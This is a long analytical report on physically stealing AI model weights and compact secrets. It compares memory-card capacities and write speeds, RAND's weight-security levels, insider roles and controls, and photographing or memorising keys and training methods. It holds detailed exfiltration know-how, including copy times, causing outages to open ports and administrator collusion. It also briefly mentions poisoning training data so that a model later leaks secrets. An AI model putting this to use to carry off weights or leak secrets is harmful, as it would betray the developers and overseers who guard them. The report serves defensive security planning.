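The guaranteed speed can understate how fast a card writes, because it is a minimum under the SD Association's test conditions. A good card may write several times faster, so a defender cannot rely on a V30 card taking the full 9.7 hours. To judge how quickly weights could leave, a cautious defender should use the maximum speed of the fastest device that would work with the facility's equipment.

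### When a card is as fast as an SSD

Some full-size SD cards have a second row of contacts for a faster connection called UHS-II. *Nextorage launches 1TB V90 SD card with 300MB/s read and write speeds* (Templado, November 2026) describes one such card, and Sims describes a 2 TB version from SanDisk with about the same maximum speed. Copying 1.05 TB onto SanDisk's card would take 58 minutes at 300 MB/s and 3.2 hours at the guaranteed minimum of 90 MB/s.

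SD Express is faster because it connects a card the way a computer connects its internal SSD. The SD Association puts the top speed at about 1 GB/s for one version of the standard and 4 GB/s for a later one. The cards in shops are slower. Sims gives SanDisk's microSD Express cards a maximum write speed of 650 MB/s and a sustained minimum of 220 MB/s. Copying the 610 GB version of Mistral Large 4 would take 16 to 46 minutes at these speeds, compared with 56 minutes at the maximum speed of Lexar's card. The gain in guaranteed speed matters more, since 220 MB/s is about seven times the V30 minimum.

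These cards still hold less than the slower ones. SanDisk's largest was 512 GB when Sims wrote, but the company has since launched a 1 TB card, according to GamesRadar+'s *SanDisk finally launched a 1 TB microSD Express Card*. The 1 TB card can hold the 4-bit version of Large 4 but is slightly too small for the 8-bit version.

SD Express speeds also require a compatible reader. *Transcend Launches RDE3 microSD Express Card Reader* (Pabia, 2026) describes one that transfers up to 900 MB/s through a USB port. In an older slot, the card drops back to UHS-I speed.

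CFexpress cards combine high capacity with high speed. Sandisk's 4 TB card writes at up to 3,500 MB/s, so 1.05 TB would take five minutes. At its sustained rating of 1,600 MB/s, it would take 11 minutes. PetaPixel's *AGI's 2TB microSD Card Reaches the Maximum Capacity of the Format* (2024) mentions a small external SSD from Sabrent that also holds up to 4 TB and transfers up to 1,500 MB/s, about the same as the card's sustained rate.

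AGI's 8 TB portable SSD uses SATA, an older connection that carries at most about 600 MB/s. Copying to it would take about half an hour, slightly longer than copying to a microSD Express card at its maximum speed. Ordinary SD and microSD cards are still slower to copy to than fast SSDs, but a defender can't infer a device's speed from whether its maker calls it a card or a drive.

### Whether cards grow faster than models

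The dates when microSD cards went on sale do not show storage becoming denser faster than models grew. Such a trend would make the size of a model's weights a weaker defence against theft on a carried device every year.

Shilov reported the first 1 TB card in May 2019, at $450. PetaPixel reported that AGI released a 2 TB card in the United States in January 2024, but TechRadar still could not find it in shops four months later. SanDisk released its 2 TB card in November 2024. Capacity therefore took between four and a half and five and a half years to double from 1 TB to 2 TB, depending on which 2 TB card is counted as the first. The next doubling would take at most about three years if a 4 TB card reached shops before the end of 2026.

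Manufacturers announce larger cards well before selling them. Kioxia (2022) had working 2 TB prototypes in September 2022, more than a year before anyone sold such a card. SanDisk's 1 TB SD card went on sale three years after it was shown at a trade fair, according to DIYPhotography's *SanDisk Unveils Huge Capacity 4TB microSD and 8TB SD Cards*. A forecast based on announcement dates would therefore be years too early in predicting when thieves could get larger cards.

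Models have grown faster than microSD cards over roughly the same period. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, or 350 GB at 16 bits each. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters, but its file is only about 4.5 times as large because Moonshot publishes it in a 4-bit format. The capacity of the largest microSD card on sale only doubled. A 1 TB card could have held GPT-3 almost three times over, but a 2 TB card can hold only one copy of Kimi K3.

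Two models are limited evidence for a trend. Card capacity is also an imperfect measure of density, because standards and weak demand can keep manufacturers from selling cards with as much memory as they could fit. A full-size SD card has almost ten times the volume of a microSD card, but the SDXC standard limits both to 2 TB. Digital Camera World doubts that many people will want an 8 TB card when few, if any, cameras support one.

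The claim that density will outrun model growth is thus unproven, but a thief doesn't need it to be true. At the density of today's 2 TB microSD cards, a model would need about 24 trillion parameters at 4 bits each to fill one cubic centimetre. If models grew that large, their weights would take up a few more cards but still be easy to carry.

Larger models take longer to copy. The 1 TB card of 2019 and Lexar's card of 2026 are both in class V30, so both have a guaranteed speed of 30 MB/s. At that speed, GPT-3 would have taken 3.2 hours to copy, and Kimi K3 would take more than 14. Copying Kimi K3 to Sandisk's 4 TB CFexpress card would take 16 minutes at the card's sustained rating.

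## When weights can be physically carried out

A 2 TB memory card can hold the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4, and anyone can carry such a card in a pocket. It is tempting to conclude that anyone in the building can walk out with the model. But for that to happen, four other things must be true:

- The person can reach the weights in readable form, not just an encrypted copy.
- A machine that has the weights will write them to the card.
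- The copy finishes before anyone notices and steps in.
- The card leaves the building.

If any of these conditions is false, the theft fails, so a defender can stop it with access rights and encryption, closed ports, logging and two-person work, or exit screening.

No control works every time. If each of these four fails in one attempt out of ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together in one attempt out of 10,000. But a single administrator may hold the passwords, configure the ports and manage the logs. Only exit screening could then stop that person, and the chance of failure returns to one in ten. RAND therefore counts only independent layers of security, which should hold even if every other layer has failed. It recommends two such layers at WSL3, four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5.

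### Copying onto a device from outside

Most employees need a model's answers, not its weights, so the simplest control is to let very few accounts read the weight file. At WSL3, RAND allows direct read access only in an isolated room, because anyone who can read the file can copy it. Elsewhere, staff use software that the security team has approved. For everyday work, it takes in text and returns text. For research, it also returns some intermediate results of the model's calculations.

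The software must not let anyone extract the full weights, even over many requests. This rules out a function that returns any single parameter on request. It also rules out many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, because they need the full weights. Researchers would have to give up these tools or use them in the isolated room.

Encryption makes a copied file useless to anyone without the key, but it protects weights only while they are stored. A server has to decrypt them to run the model. Computing on encrypted weights is not yet practical, according to a paper on confidential inference by the security research company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. A running server therefore has readable weights in the memory of its AI chips and, while the model is loading, often in its ordinary memory too.

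Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The hardware isolates the model's processing and memory from the rest of the machine and provides cryptographic proof of which software is running there. RAND recommends that the decryption key exist only inside the isolated part, and that the code there output only the model's answers. Even an administrator who controlled the server would then have no readable file to copy. In 2024, however, RAND cautioned that the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, which is a serious gap when a thief may have physical access to the server.

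Someone who can read the weights still needs a machine that accepts a storage device to copy them. At WSL3, RAND recommends software that disables USB ports for unapproved devices. At WSL4, staff remove the ports or fill them with epoxy, and at WSL5, they must physically disable them. Software restrictions do little against an administrator who can change them.

Closed ports can stop someone from copying weights even if a guard at the entrance has missed a memory card. But the ports have to be closed on every machine that can read the weights, because a thief needs only one that is open. This rule is hardest to keep during an outage, when engineers want to plug in diagnostic equipment. RAND warns that an attacker may cause an outage for this reason, so at WSL5 it forbids connecting outside devices to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault.

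A post on the forum LessWrong, *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, proposes a similar restriction for outside auditors who need to examine a company's models. They would work on a laptop that has no USB ports and does little more than connect to the company's research tools, so information could reach them only through the screen. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits per second. At that rate, reading 1.05 TB would take about 2,700 years, and reading the hypothetical 151 GB version of Mistral Large 4 would take about 380 years.

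If a port is open, the defender may have as little as nine minutes to notice a copy onto a fast SSD. A log that records who opened the file helps an investigator afterwards, but it stops the theft only if it triggers an alarm during the copy. The alarm has to respond to large writes to removable devices, which should almost never happen in a well-run compute hall. Large reads are a poor trigger because servers read the entire file whenever they load the model.

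Requiring staff to work in pairs makes it harder for anyone to finish copying the weights unnoticed. Under RAND's WSL3 rules, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights. These approvals also make alarms easier to interpret, because staff can check any full copy against a short list of approved ones.

Exit screening is the least reliable of these controls against something as small as a microSD card. It works better with an alarm, because guards can then hold everyone at the door while the security team investigates.

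### Taking a drive that is already inside

Servers and storage systems already contain drives. A person who removes one does not need to bring in a device, find an open port or wait for a copy to finish, so a ban on bringing in devices does not prevent this kind of theft, however strictly guards enforce it.

A 245 TB data-centre SSD can hold 116 copies of the 16-bit version of Mistral Large 4. Large storage systems often spread each file over many drives, so one drive may contain only fragments of a model. But a server that runs the model may keep a complete copy on its own drive to load it faster.

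The main defence is encryption at rest. RAND recommends keys of at least 128 bits at WSL1 and 256 bits from WSL2 upwards. There are about 10^77 possible 256-bit keys, too many for a thief to find the right one by guessing. The key must be stored separately from the weights, because a thief who takes a drive containing both can decrypt the weights. From WSL2, RAND requires a separate key management system. The thief would then also have to steal the key, which at 32 bytes is a compact secret.

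Encryption also has to cover every drive that has ever held the weights, including those with backups, old checkpoints and temporary copies, because a thief needs only one drive with a readable copy.

Someone may also take the whole server. RAND cites a 2007 break-in at a Chicago data centre, where thieves incapacitated the guard and took server equipment worth thousands of dollars. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Nothing suggests that these thieves wanted the data, but a thief who did would have had the drives and any keys stored on them. Unplugging a server normally clears the readable weights from its memory. But RAND warns that encrypted devices can sometimes be vulnerable even when off, so a developer should treat a missing server as a possible loss of the weights.

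Drives also leave data centres routinely, when technicians replace failed or obsolete ones. RAND describes discarded storage as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker if no one has wiped or destroyed it. Destroying old drives on site removes this opportunity. It also means no drive has a legitimate reason to leave, so the guard can stop every drive without judging whether paperwork is genuine. The company can no longer return faulty drives to the manufacturer, but this costs little compared with training a model.

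A drive inventory lists the serial number and location of each drive, and staff regularly compare the list with what is in the building. It should include drives awaiting destruction, because no server will send an alert if one of those goes missing. An inventory can't prevent a theft, but if a server sends an alert as soon as a drive is removed, guards may have time to stop the thief from leaving. A monthly count would come too late for that, though the developer would still learn that a drive was missing.

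Exit screening is more useful against drives holding model weights than against memory cards. A typical data-centre SSD has more than 600 times the volume of a microSD card, so guards have a much better chance of finding it.

### A technician, a researcher and an administrator

How well these controls work depends on what access the thief has. A technician may work in the compute hall but have no login, a researcher may be able to use the weights but never enter the hall, and an administrator may have both kinds of access.

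| | Technician | Researcher | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can this person reach readable weights? | Only on an unencrypted drive | Only if the software allows a full read | Often |
| Will a machine write them to a device? | Not without a login | Yes, if an office computer has an open port | Yes, if only software closes the ports |
| Can the theft go unnoticed? | Yes, if no one tracks the drives | Yes, if no one limits or monitors data leaving the hall | Yes, if the administrator also controls the logs |
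| Which exit matters? | The hall's | The office's | The hall's |
| What is the most important control? | Encryption at rest | Approved software and output limits | Approval and supervision by other people |

The technician can easily remove a drive but can't read it if it is encrypted. But RAND explains that someone with physical access to a machine can usually get its data, because they can leave behind a device that records passwords or keys for later use. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners did this at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. An entry check can therefore help against the technician by stopping such a device on its way in. RAND also recommends searching the premises for unauthorised devices about once a month at WSL3, and inspecting every device on the isolated network about once a week at WSL5.

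The researcher would have to move the weights over the company's network to an office computer and then onto a card, so controls at the doors of the compute hall wouldn't stop the theft. A common office connection of 1 gigabit per second could move 1.05 TB in 2 hours and 20 minutes, and a connection ten times faster would need 14 minutes. The limit on outgoing data has to be at the boundary of the hall, because a limit on data leaving the company for the internet wouldn't stop a transfer inside the company. RAND's rules for WSL4 provide for this by treating the developer's own offices as outside the protected area when that area is a whole data centre.

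The researcher's task is much easier if the weights are already in the office. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working on the highest level of protection. A company laptop is an approved device, so it would pass both a device ban and a bag check. Disk encryption wouldn't help either, because the researcher knows the password. RAND already rules out weights on laptops at WSL2. Thiergart's informal estimate was that most leading developers had only just reached that level in May 2025, and she thought some were much lower.

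The administrator is the most dangerous of the three because this person may be able to read the weights, reopen a port, delete the log entry and carry out the card. Outsiders can also try to recruit an administrator. The experts whom RAND consulted estimated a 60 to 80 percent chance that bribery or persuasion would help the most capable attackers in class OC3, such as criminal groups, and a chance of more than 80 percent for OC5, the most capable states. These are rough judgements about an average technology company with only basic security, so the figures for a well-defended AI developer should be lower.

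The best response may be to ensure that no one has both a login and access to the hall. If administrators work remotely and the people who enter the hall have no logins, a thief of the third kind has to persuade a colleague to help. RAND anticipates such collusion and recommends for WSL4 that neither one person nor two people together be able to reach the servers without further approval. Small teams will find this difficult, especially at night, when the person on call may be the only one who can fix a fault.

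### What RAND recommends at each level

RAND's 2024 benchmarks combine these controls into five levels, each including everything from the levels below it. The table lists the rules that matter most for preventing physical removal.

| Level | Copies of the weights | Ways to use the weights | Physical access and carried media |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Staff keep sensitive data on company systems, and the company trusts them to do so | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and a log records it | Most copies are in the guarded data centres of cloud providers |
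| WSL2 | Only on servers; the company blocks improper copies or searches for them | Staff log in with a hardware security key | Only authorised people may enter; the company restricts and logs visits |
| WSL3 | In a few central locations; several people approve each new copy | Approved software, limited output or an isolated room | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route to the servers; frequent sweeps for intruders |
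| WSL4 | In isolated systems, with hardware that limits total output to about 5 percent of the weights' size a year | Simple, specialised hardware handles every connection to the outside | No phones, laptops or USB drives in or near the protected area; guards and digital systems watch every route |
| WSL5 | On a completely isolated network or inside tamper-resistant hardware | Outside connections only where the running product needs them | Armed guards; no one works alone; several people approve anything that carries information out |

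The largest change comes at WSL3, the first level that accounts for insiders. WSL3 also limits how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights with limited output, and up to 50 may use the isolated room. The experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

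A general ban on devices near the servers appears only at WSL4. At WSL3, guards must keep electronic devices out of the isolated room, but elsewhere the protection comes mainly from approved software and closed ports. A developer aiming for WSL3 could therefore tolerate a phone in the compute hall if no machine there would write the weights to it.

At WSL5, RAND requires that any device carrying information out of the isolated network have room for at most a hundredth of the full weights, which is 21 GB for the 16-bit version of Mistral Large 4. The device must also be encrypted and easy to destroy. RAND suggests optical discs. A 4.7 GB DVD would meet the size limit, but a 25 GB Blu-ray disc would not.

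No more than 50 GB may leave the isolated network each month across all routes combined. At that rate, the 2.1 TB file would take three and a half years to leave, the published 4-bit version one year, and the hypothetical 151 GB version about three months. A fixed limit in gigabytes protects less as compression improves. Several people also have to review each transfer, so RAND does not rely on the limit alone.

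RAND stresses that its benchmarks are not a formal standard, and official American guidance was still in draft in the summer of 2026. That July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website, quotes the draft's advice to use encryption, strict access management and sometimes physical isolation from other networks. The quoted passage recommends these measures to protect training data, not to keep weights from leaving.

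### Buildings designed for the highest level

In 2024, RAND considered WSL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described a facility for that level and concluded that developers could build it with proven technology. The facility is only for running finished models. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them through data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check the most important components, and the hardware has only the functions it needs.

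This design makes it harder to carry out a model's weights in several ways. A facility that does no training has no researchers who need the full weights. Its software is fixed, so staff have few reasons to load new code or connect a diagnostic laptop. It also restricts physical access, so there are fewer opportunities to remove a drive. But these restrictions make the design unsuitable for most commercial work, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would not protect the copies that a developer keeps elsewhere for training and research, so a thief could target those instead.

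The SL5 Task Force is working on a standard for the whole of AI development. More than 50 people take part, including decision-makers from AI developers, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. Walls, doors and checkpoints are hard to change later, so a developer has to decide early how it will control what people carry.

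The chapter *ICD 705 Facility Requirements*, in a web edition of the standard, takes its construction rules from those for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secret material. Which rules apply to an AI facility depends on whether the developer mainly wants to prevent the theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also wants to protect its algorithms and guard against sabotage and AI systems that act on their own. A building that adequately protects weights may therefore not be secure enough for algorithms.

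Another chapter, *Security Architecture*, places the systems that use the weights directly in "Weight Enclaves", separate from the rest of the developer's secure network. Training and inference take place inside the enclaves under the strictest rules, while other research can continue outside, including at remote locations. This keeps the weights away from most staff without requiring everyone to work in the data centre. Thiergart had argued in her 2025 talk that it would be extremely hard to persuade the best engineers to move to a data centre.

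The standard's *Open Questions* include how to train one model at several sites if data can move between them only on physical media. Authorised staff would then carry drives out of the building as part of their normal work. Encryption and two-person transport would reduce the risk, but guards could no longer enforce the simple rule that nothing leaves. They would need a reliable way to tell an approved drive from a stolen one.

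### What is publicly known about such thefts

Brown and colleagues estimated how long a theft of weights takes, but only for a thief who "is not a physical insider". In their scenario, the thief has broken into a server and hides the weights in the model's answers to fake user accounts. The time needed is:

days = compressed size ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can hide weights)

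They also assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance were 1 percent, a theft lasting 100 days would succeed 37 percent of the time, and one lasting five days would succeed 95 percent. Compression therefore helps a network thief a lot in their model, because it cuts the time needed from months to days.

The formula doesn't describe someone who copies weights onto a card. Copying takes minutes or hours, depending on the write speed, and the risk of detection is concentrated in a few moments, such as connecting the card and passing the guard, rather than building up evenly over days.

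There is little public information about whether anyone has stolen the weights of a leading model by physically carrying them out. RAND does not attribute the Meta or Mistral leaks to a carried device. The press report it cites on Meta's model says that the weights leaked online, which does not establish how they first left the company's control.

Thieves do use this route for other data. RAND notes that a USB drive is the usual way for data to leave a network with no outside connection. It also cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach such networks over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. In a collection of more than 20,000 data breaches reported in the United States, almost 12 percent involved a physical element. That category may be broader than theft on a carried device, and few of the organisations would have had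 files as large as model weights, so the figure can't be used to estimate the risk to an AI developer.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a loss, or may not know about it. A stolen drive leaves an empty slot in a server, but copying a file leaves the original in place and may leave no evidence if no log recorded it.

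## What fits in a photograph or in memory

To steal a model's weights, a thief needs a storage device and a machine that will write to it. A thief can carry a compact secret out of the building in a photograph or in memory. If employees photograph a file they are allowed to open, the computer's log may record nothing unusual.

The table compares four compact secrets with the 8-bit weights of Mistral Large 4. For the secrets, it assumes 40 characters per line of code and 60 lines per photographed screen, or 2,400 characters per photograph. For the weights, it assumes 5,000 readable characters per photograph and counts each byte as one character.

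| Secret | Size | Photographs | What an expert could remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 1 | All of it, with deliberate effort |
| Idea explained in a few sentences | about 500 bytes | 1 | The idea, though not the wording |
| Configuration of 200 lines | 8 KB | 4 | The most important settings |
| Training code of 40,000 lines | 1.6 MB | about 670 | The design and a few numbers |
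| Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits | 1.05 TB | about 210 million | None of the file |

### From a key to a codebase

People usually write a key in hexadecimal, which has 16 symbols that each stand for four bits. A 256-bit key has 64 characters, less than two lines of code. The key is a random number, so nobody can shorten or paraphrase it.

Ideas are different, because a listener who knows the field can fill in what the speaker leaves out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list published examples in their three categories (training, post-training and running a finished model), and each category includes some very short ones.

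Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for instance, is a post-training technique for making adapters. A model keeps many of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. Retraining a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns means adjusting 16.8 million numbers. With LoRA, the developer leaves W unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, whose product is added to it:

new matrix = W + B × A

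If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. A competent engineer could rebuild the basic technique from this description. Another technique improves a finished model's answers without changing any parameters. The user adds "let's think step by step" to a question. That phrase is 24 characters long, shorter than a written-out key.

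A configuration file lists the settings for a training run, such as how strongly each step adjusts the parameters and how much of each kind of data the model sees. Its exact values matter, but many of its 200 lines may be file names and standard choices that a thief could do without. A training codebase contains far more detail, but much of it may be ordinary engineering that any good team could write itself.

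The table therefore gives the sizes of particular files or descriptions, not of the insights themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not assign separate controls to each kind of insight, because one training recipe can exist as code, as internal documentation and in its developers' heads. A thief could steal the code or the document, or get a developer to describe the recipe. Someone who classifies a method as "40,000 lines of code" and relies on its size to protect it may overlook the three-sentence summary on a slide.

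### Properties other than size

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties, including size, access and medium. Access is the number of people who need the insight for their work. A small team can keep some insights to itself, but engineers across the company may need others, which gives a thief more people to approach and more screens to look at. The medium is where the insight exists, such as a design document, a piece of code or an expert's memory, and it determines which methods of theft can work.

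Observability is how much outsiders can infer about a secret without entering the building. The idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was easy to notice and imitate once such models were on the market. A subtle change in training, however, may leave no visible sign in the product. Checking bags and phones does little to protect a secret that customers can work out from the product, so a developer gains more by concentrating on secrets that they can't work out.

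The other two properties affect how much a thief would want the insight. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, hardware and tasks. A technique that suits only one company's unusual chips is a less attractive target than one that improves almost any language model.

Shelf life is how long an insight stays valuable, which depends on when something better replaces it and when somebody else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An insight that halved it again would be worth roughly eight months of average progress. This is only a guide to how long the lead would last, because a rival might make the same discovery next week or not for years. A cryptographic key, by contrast, stays valuable for as long as something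 valuable is encrypted with it.

### How much a photograph holds

Four photographs are enough for the 200-line configuration. The whole codebase would need about 670, which would take nearly two hours at one every ten seconds. A thief who knows which parts matter needs far fewer. If the valuable methods occupy 1 percent of the code, they fit in seven photographs.

A photograph preserves exact values that a person would forget, but a thief has to convert the image to text before running the code. If the conversion gets one character in a thousand wrong, the full codebase will contain 1,600 errors, and some of them will stop it from working. Someone who only wants to understand the method can read past most of these errors. The size of the codebase therefore makes it slightly harder to steal working code with a camera, but does very little to protect the ideas in it.

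Weights are far too large to steal this way. At one per second, day and night, 210 million photographs of 5,000 characters each would take more than six and a half years. Even the hypothetical 151 GB version of Mistral Large 4 would require 30 million photographs, which would take almost a year.

These figures underestimate how long the theft would take. An ordinary screen of code has only about half as many characters as the calculation assumes, and most bytes in a weight file do not correspond to a readable character. Writing each byte in hexadecimal takes two characters, which doubles the time to more than 13 years. At 3 MB each, 210 million photographs would also take up 630 TB, or 600 times as much storage as the weights. Software could generate denser images, which would reduce all these figures, but it would have to run where the weights are stored.

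A phone is therefore a threat to weights mainly because it can store them, and to compact secrets mainly because it can photograph them. The camera does not have to be in the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 1980 case in which American drug agents used a telescope to read the labels on containers in an apartment across the street.

### How much a person remembers

People take in exact information slowly. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports that Zheng and Meister surveyed tasks including typing, perception and memory, and found typical rates of about 10 bits per second, counting only information that changes the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses next. That is a tenth of the rate RAND allows for reading from a screen. At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 26 seconds to take in a 256-bit key.

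Memory competitions provide a more direct test for something the size of a key. In the event Speed Cards, competitors memorise a shuffled deck and then arrange a second deck in the same order. The number of possible orders is:

52 × 51 × 50 × … × 1 ≈ 8 × 10^67, or about 226 bits

A 256-bit key contains only 13 percent more information than a shuffled deck of cards. *Representational Tenets for Memory Athletics* (2023) gives the world record for memorizing a deck without errors as 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits per second. A grandmaster took 40.65 seconds, or between 5 and 6 bits per second. Both results are close to Zheng and Meister's estimate.

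These competitors train for years on playing cards and reproduce the order soon after memorizing it, so their times are weak evidence of how long a key would stay in memory. But a thief could take longer to memorize a key. A 256-bit key written in decimal digits is about as long as eight ten-digit phone numbers, which many people could learn with enough repetition.

With the same effort, a person could memorize only a small part of the codebase. At 8 bits per character, its 1.6 MB contain as much information as 57,000 shuffled decks. Code is repetitive, so the real figure is lower, but even a tenth of that would be 5,700 decks.

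A well-known estimate of human memory seems to contradict this. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) used several methods to estimate how much information a normal adult has learned and retained, including measuring how quickly people add information to long-term memory and how quickly they lose it. The estimates were around a billion bits, or 125 MB, enough for nearly 80 copies of the codebase.

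The comparison is misleading because Landauer estimated the total that a person accumulates over many years. Spread over 30 years with 16 waking hours a day, a billion bits comes to only 1.6 bits per second. Nobody can erase those memories and use the space for a chosen file. The 125 MB figure is also not an upper limit on what a brain could hold, as Landauer made clear in the title of a later reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). It is consistent with nobody being able to memorise a terabyte, but it does not establish whether an engineer could memorise a particular training method.

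That depends on how useful the method remains when reduced to an idea and a few numbers. Chinchilla, one of the published results on RAND's list, remains very useful in that form. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that many developers were building models too large for the amount of text they used. People in the field usually remember the result as about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A rival who had learned that number before publication could have avoided most of the experiments behind it.

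Configurations can shrink in the same way. Suppose ten of the 200 lines contain the important discoveries, and each is a three-digit number. Together they hold about 100 bits, less than half the information in the order of a shuffled deck of cards. A researcher who has worked with these numbers for months will probably have memorised them without trying.

An expert who has worked on a large codebase remembers its overall design, the hardest problems and the approaches that failed, but not enough to reproduce the files. A new employer would still need engineers and time to rebuild the system, but could avoid some of the failed approaches.

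When RAND extended its list of attacks from weights to insights, it added six entries. Five involve looking, listening or remembering: surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing out secrets in conversation, and the knowledge of former employees. The sixth is manipulating training data so that a model later leaks secrets. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered former employees a feasible route for even the weakest class of attacker. Some former employees may not realise that what they know is a trade secret. An exit search can't find what someone remembers, or distinguish an employee who intends to sell a method from one who just worked on it.

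### Trials in ordinary offices

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment as evidence that looking is often enough to steal information. Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, sent researchers posing as temporary staff into 46 companies in eight countries, and they reportedly captured sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts.

3M, which sells filters that make screens hard to read from the side, paid for the experiment. Larry Ponemon, the institute's founder, also chaired a council on visual privacy that 3M sponsored, according to 3M's *Experiments conducted in eight countries reveal high risk of low-tech hacking methods* (2016).

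3M's *New Study Exposes Visual Hacking Is A Global Problem* (2016) describes 157 trials in which a researcher walked through an office looking for exposed information. In full view of the staff, the researcher also put a stack of papers marked confidential into a briefcase and photographed a screen with a phone. Nobody intervened in 68 percent of trials, and a worker reported a possible insider threat to a supervisor in only three. The researchers captured 613 pieces of information in total.

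The 91 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a trial could succeed without the researcher seeing anything sensitive. The total includes 43 earlier trials in the United States, and Ponemon Institute's *3M Visual Hacking Experiment* (2015) describes their method in full. A trial counted as successful if the researcher saw at least one item from a broad list, and the most common finds were contact lists and directories. 88 percent of the American trials succeeded, but the institute classed only 34 of the 168 captured items as sensitive. Sensitive items therefore turned up in at most 34 of the 43 trials, or 79 percent, and in fewer if any trial produced more than one. Across all 157 trials, the average was about one sensitive item per trial.

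Each company's liaison also gave the researcher a temporary badge and usually introduced them to the staff. The trials are therefore a poor test of whether a stranger could get in, but they imitate an insider fairly well, since an insider already has a badge and a desk. Only eight of the more than 100 companies invited to the American study took part, so they may not be typical.

The report on the American trials contains errors that make its finer details unreliable. It says the researcher was not allowed to take photographs, but then describes the third task as photographing a screen. It also gives an average of 3.4 kinds of information for research and development departments, although only one trial took place in such a department and the figure from a single trial would be a whole number. The study therefore reveals very little about research and development departments, the closest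 equivalent to an AI research office.

The American results offer no good evidence that 3M's own privacy filters helped. Ponemon Institute reports that companies used privacy filters in 50 percent of the 20 trials with the fewest finds and 43 percent of the other 23, which is ten trials in each group. All three trials at the only defence and aerospace company found nothing. That sample is tiny, but it suggests that offices can avoid leaving secrets exposed.

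The trials show convincingly that colleagues often fail to challenge someone who photographs a screen. An AI developer whose staff expect visitors to behave properly probably has the same weakness. In the American study, screens accounted for 23 percent of all finds but 53 percent of the sensitive ones, so a rule about clearing papers from desks would have missed more than half of the sensitive finds.

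### The photographed screens

A criminal case in California shows how a thief might deliberately use a camera. In February 2026, a federal grand jury indicted three engineers on charges of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports 14 felony counts and says the Google secrets relate to Tensor, the processor in Pixel phones. The charges are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

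The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, alleges in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* that one of the engineers sent hundreds of files from Google to an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems detected her activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. She and her husband, who worked at another technology company, then allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of screens of confidential information from both employers.

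The night before the couple travelled to Iran that December, she allegedly took about 24 photographs of his work computer with her phone. The photographs were later opened on one of her devices in Iran. The indictment does not concern AI training methods, but their size would not have prevented someone from copying them this way. At 60 lines of code per screen, 24 photographs would have captured about 1,440 lines, or seven configurations of 200 lines.

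Prosecutors say the defendants photographed screens instead of transferring whole documents to avoid detection. If so, the company's monitoring deterred them from transferring files, but they switched to a method it could not detect. A developer that improves its monitoring of file transfers should therefore expect determined insiders to be more likely to use cameras.

It's unclear from the press release where the couple took the photographs. The location matters because a work computer can display the same secrets at home, where no guard checks for phones. The case also doesn't show how common such thefts are. Investigators had found the earlier file transfers, and an employee who used only a camera might never have attracted their attention.

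### The key that opens the weights

The decryption key is the hardest compact secret to classify. It contains no technical insight and is worthless by itself, but a thief who has also stolen a drive of encrypted weights can use it to recover a working copy of the model.

The drive and the key do not have to leave together. One person could take the drive in March and another could supply the key in June. Neither theft does much harm alone, but a developer that loses an encrypted drive should not treat the loss as minor. The key is then the only remaining protection for those weights, because their size no longer helps once they have left the facility.

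Even so, a 32-byte key is much easier to protect than a training method of the same length, because a server can use the key without showing it to anyone, while researchers have to know a method to use it. Developers can store keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key internally and do not release it in readable form. Nobody can photograph or memorise a key that never appears on a screen, so a thief needs access to the machine that uses the key or to the hardware that stores it.

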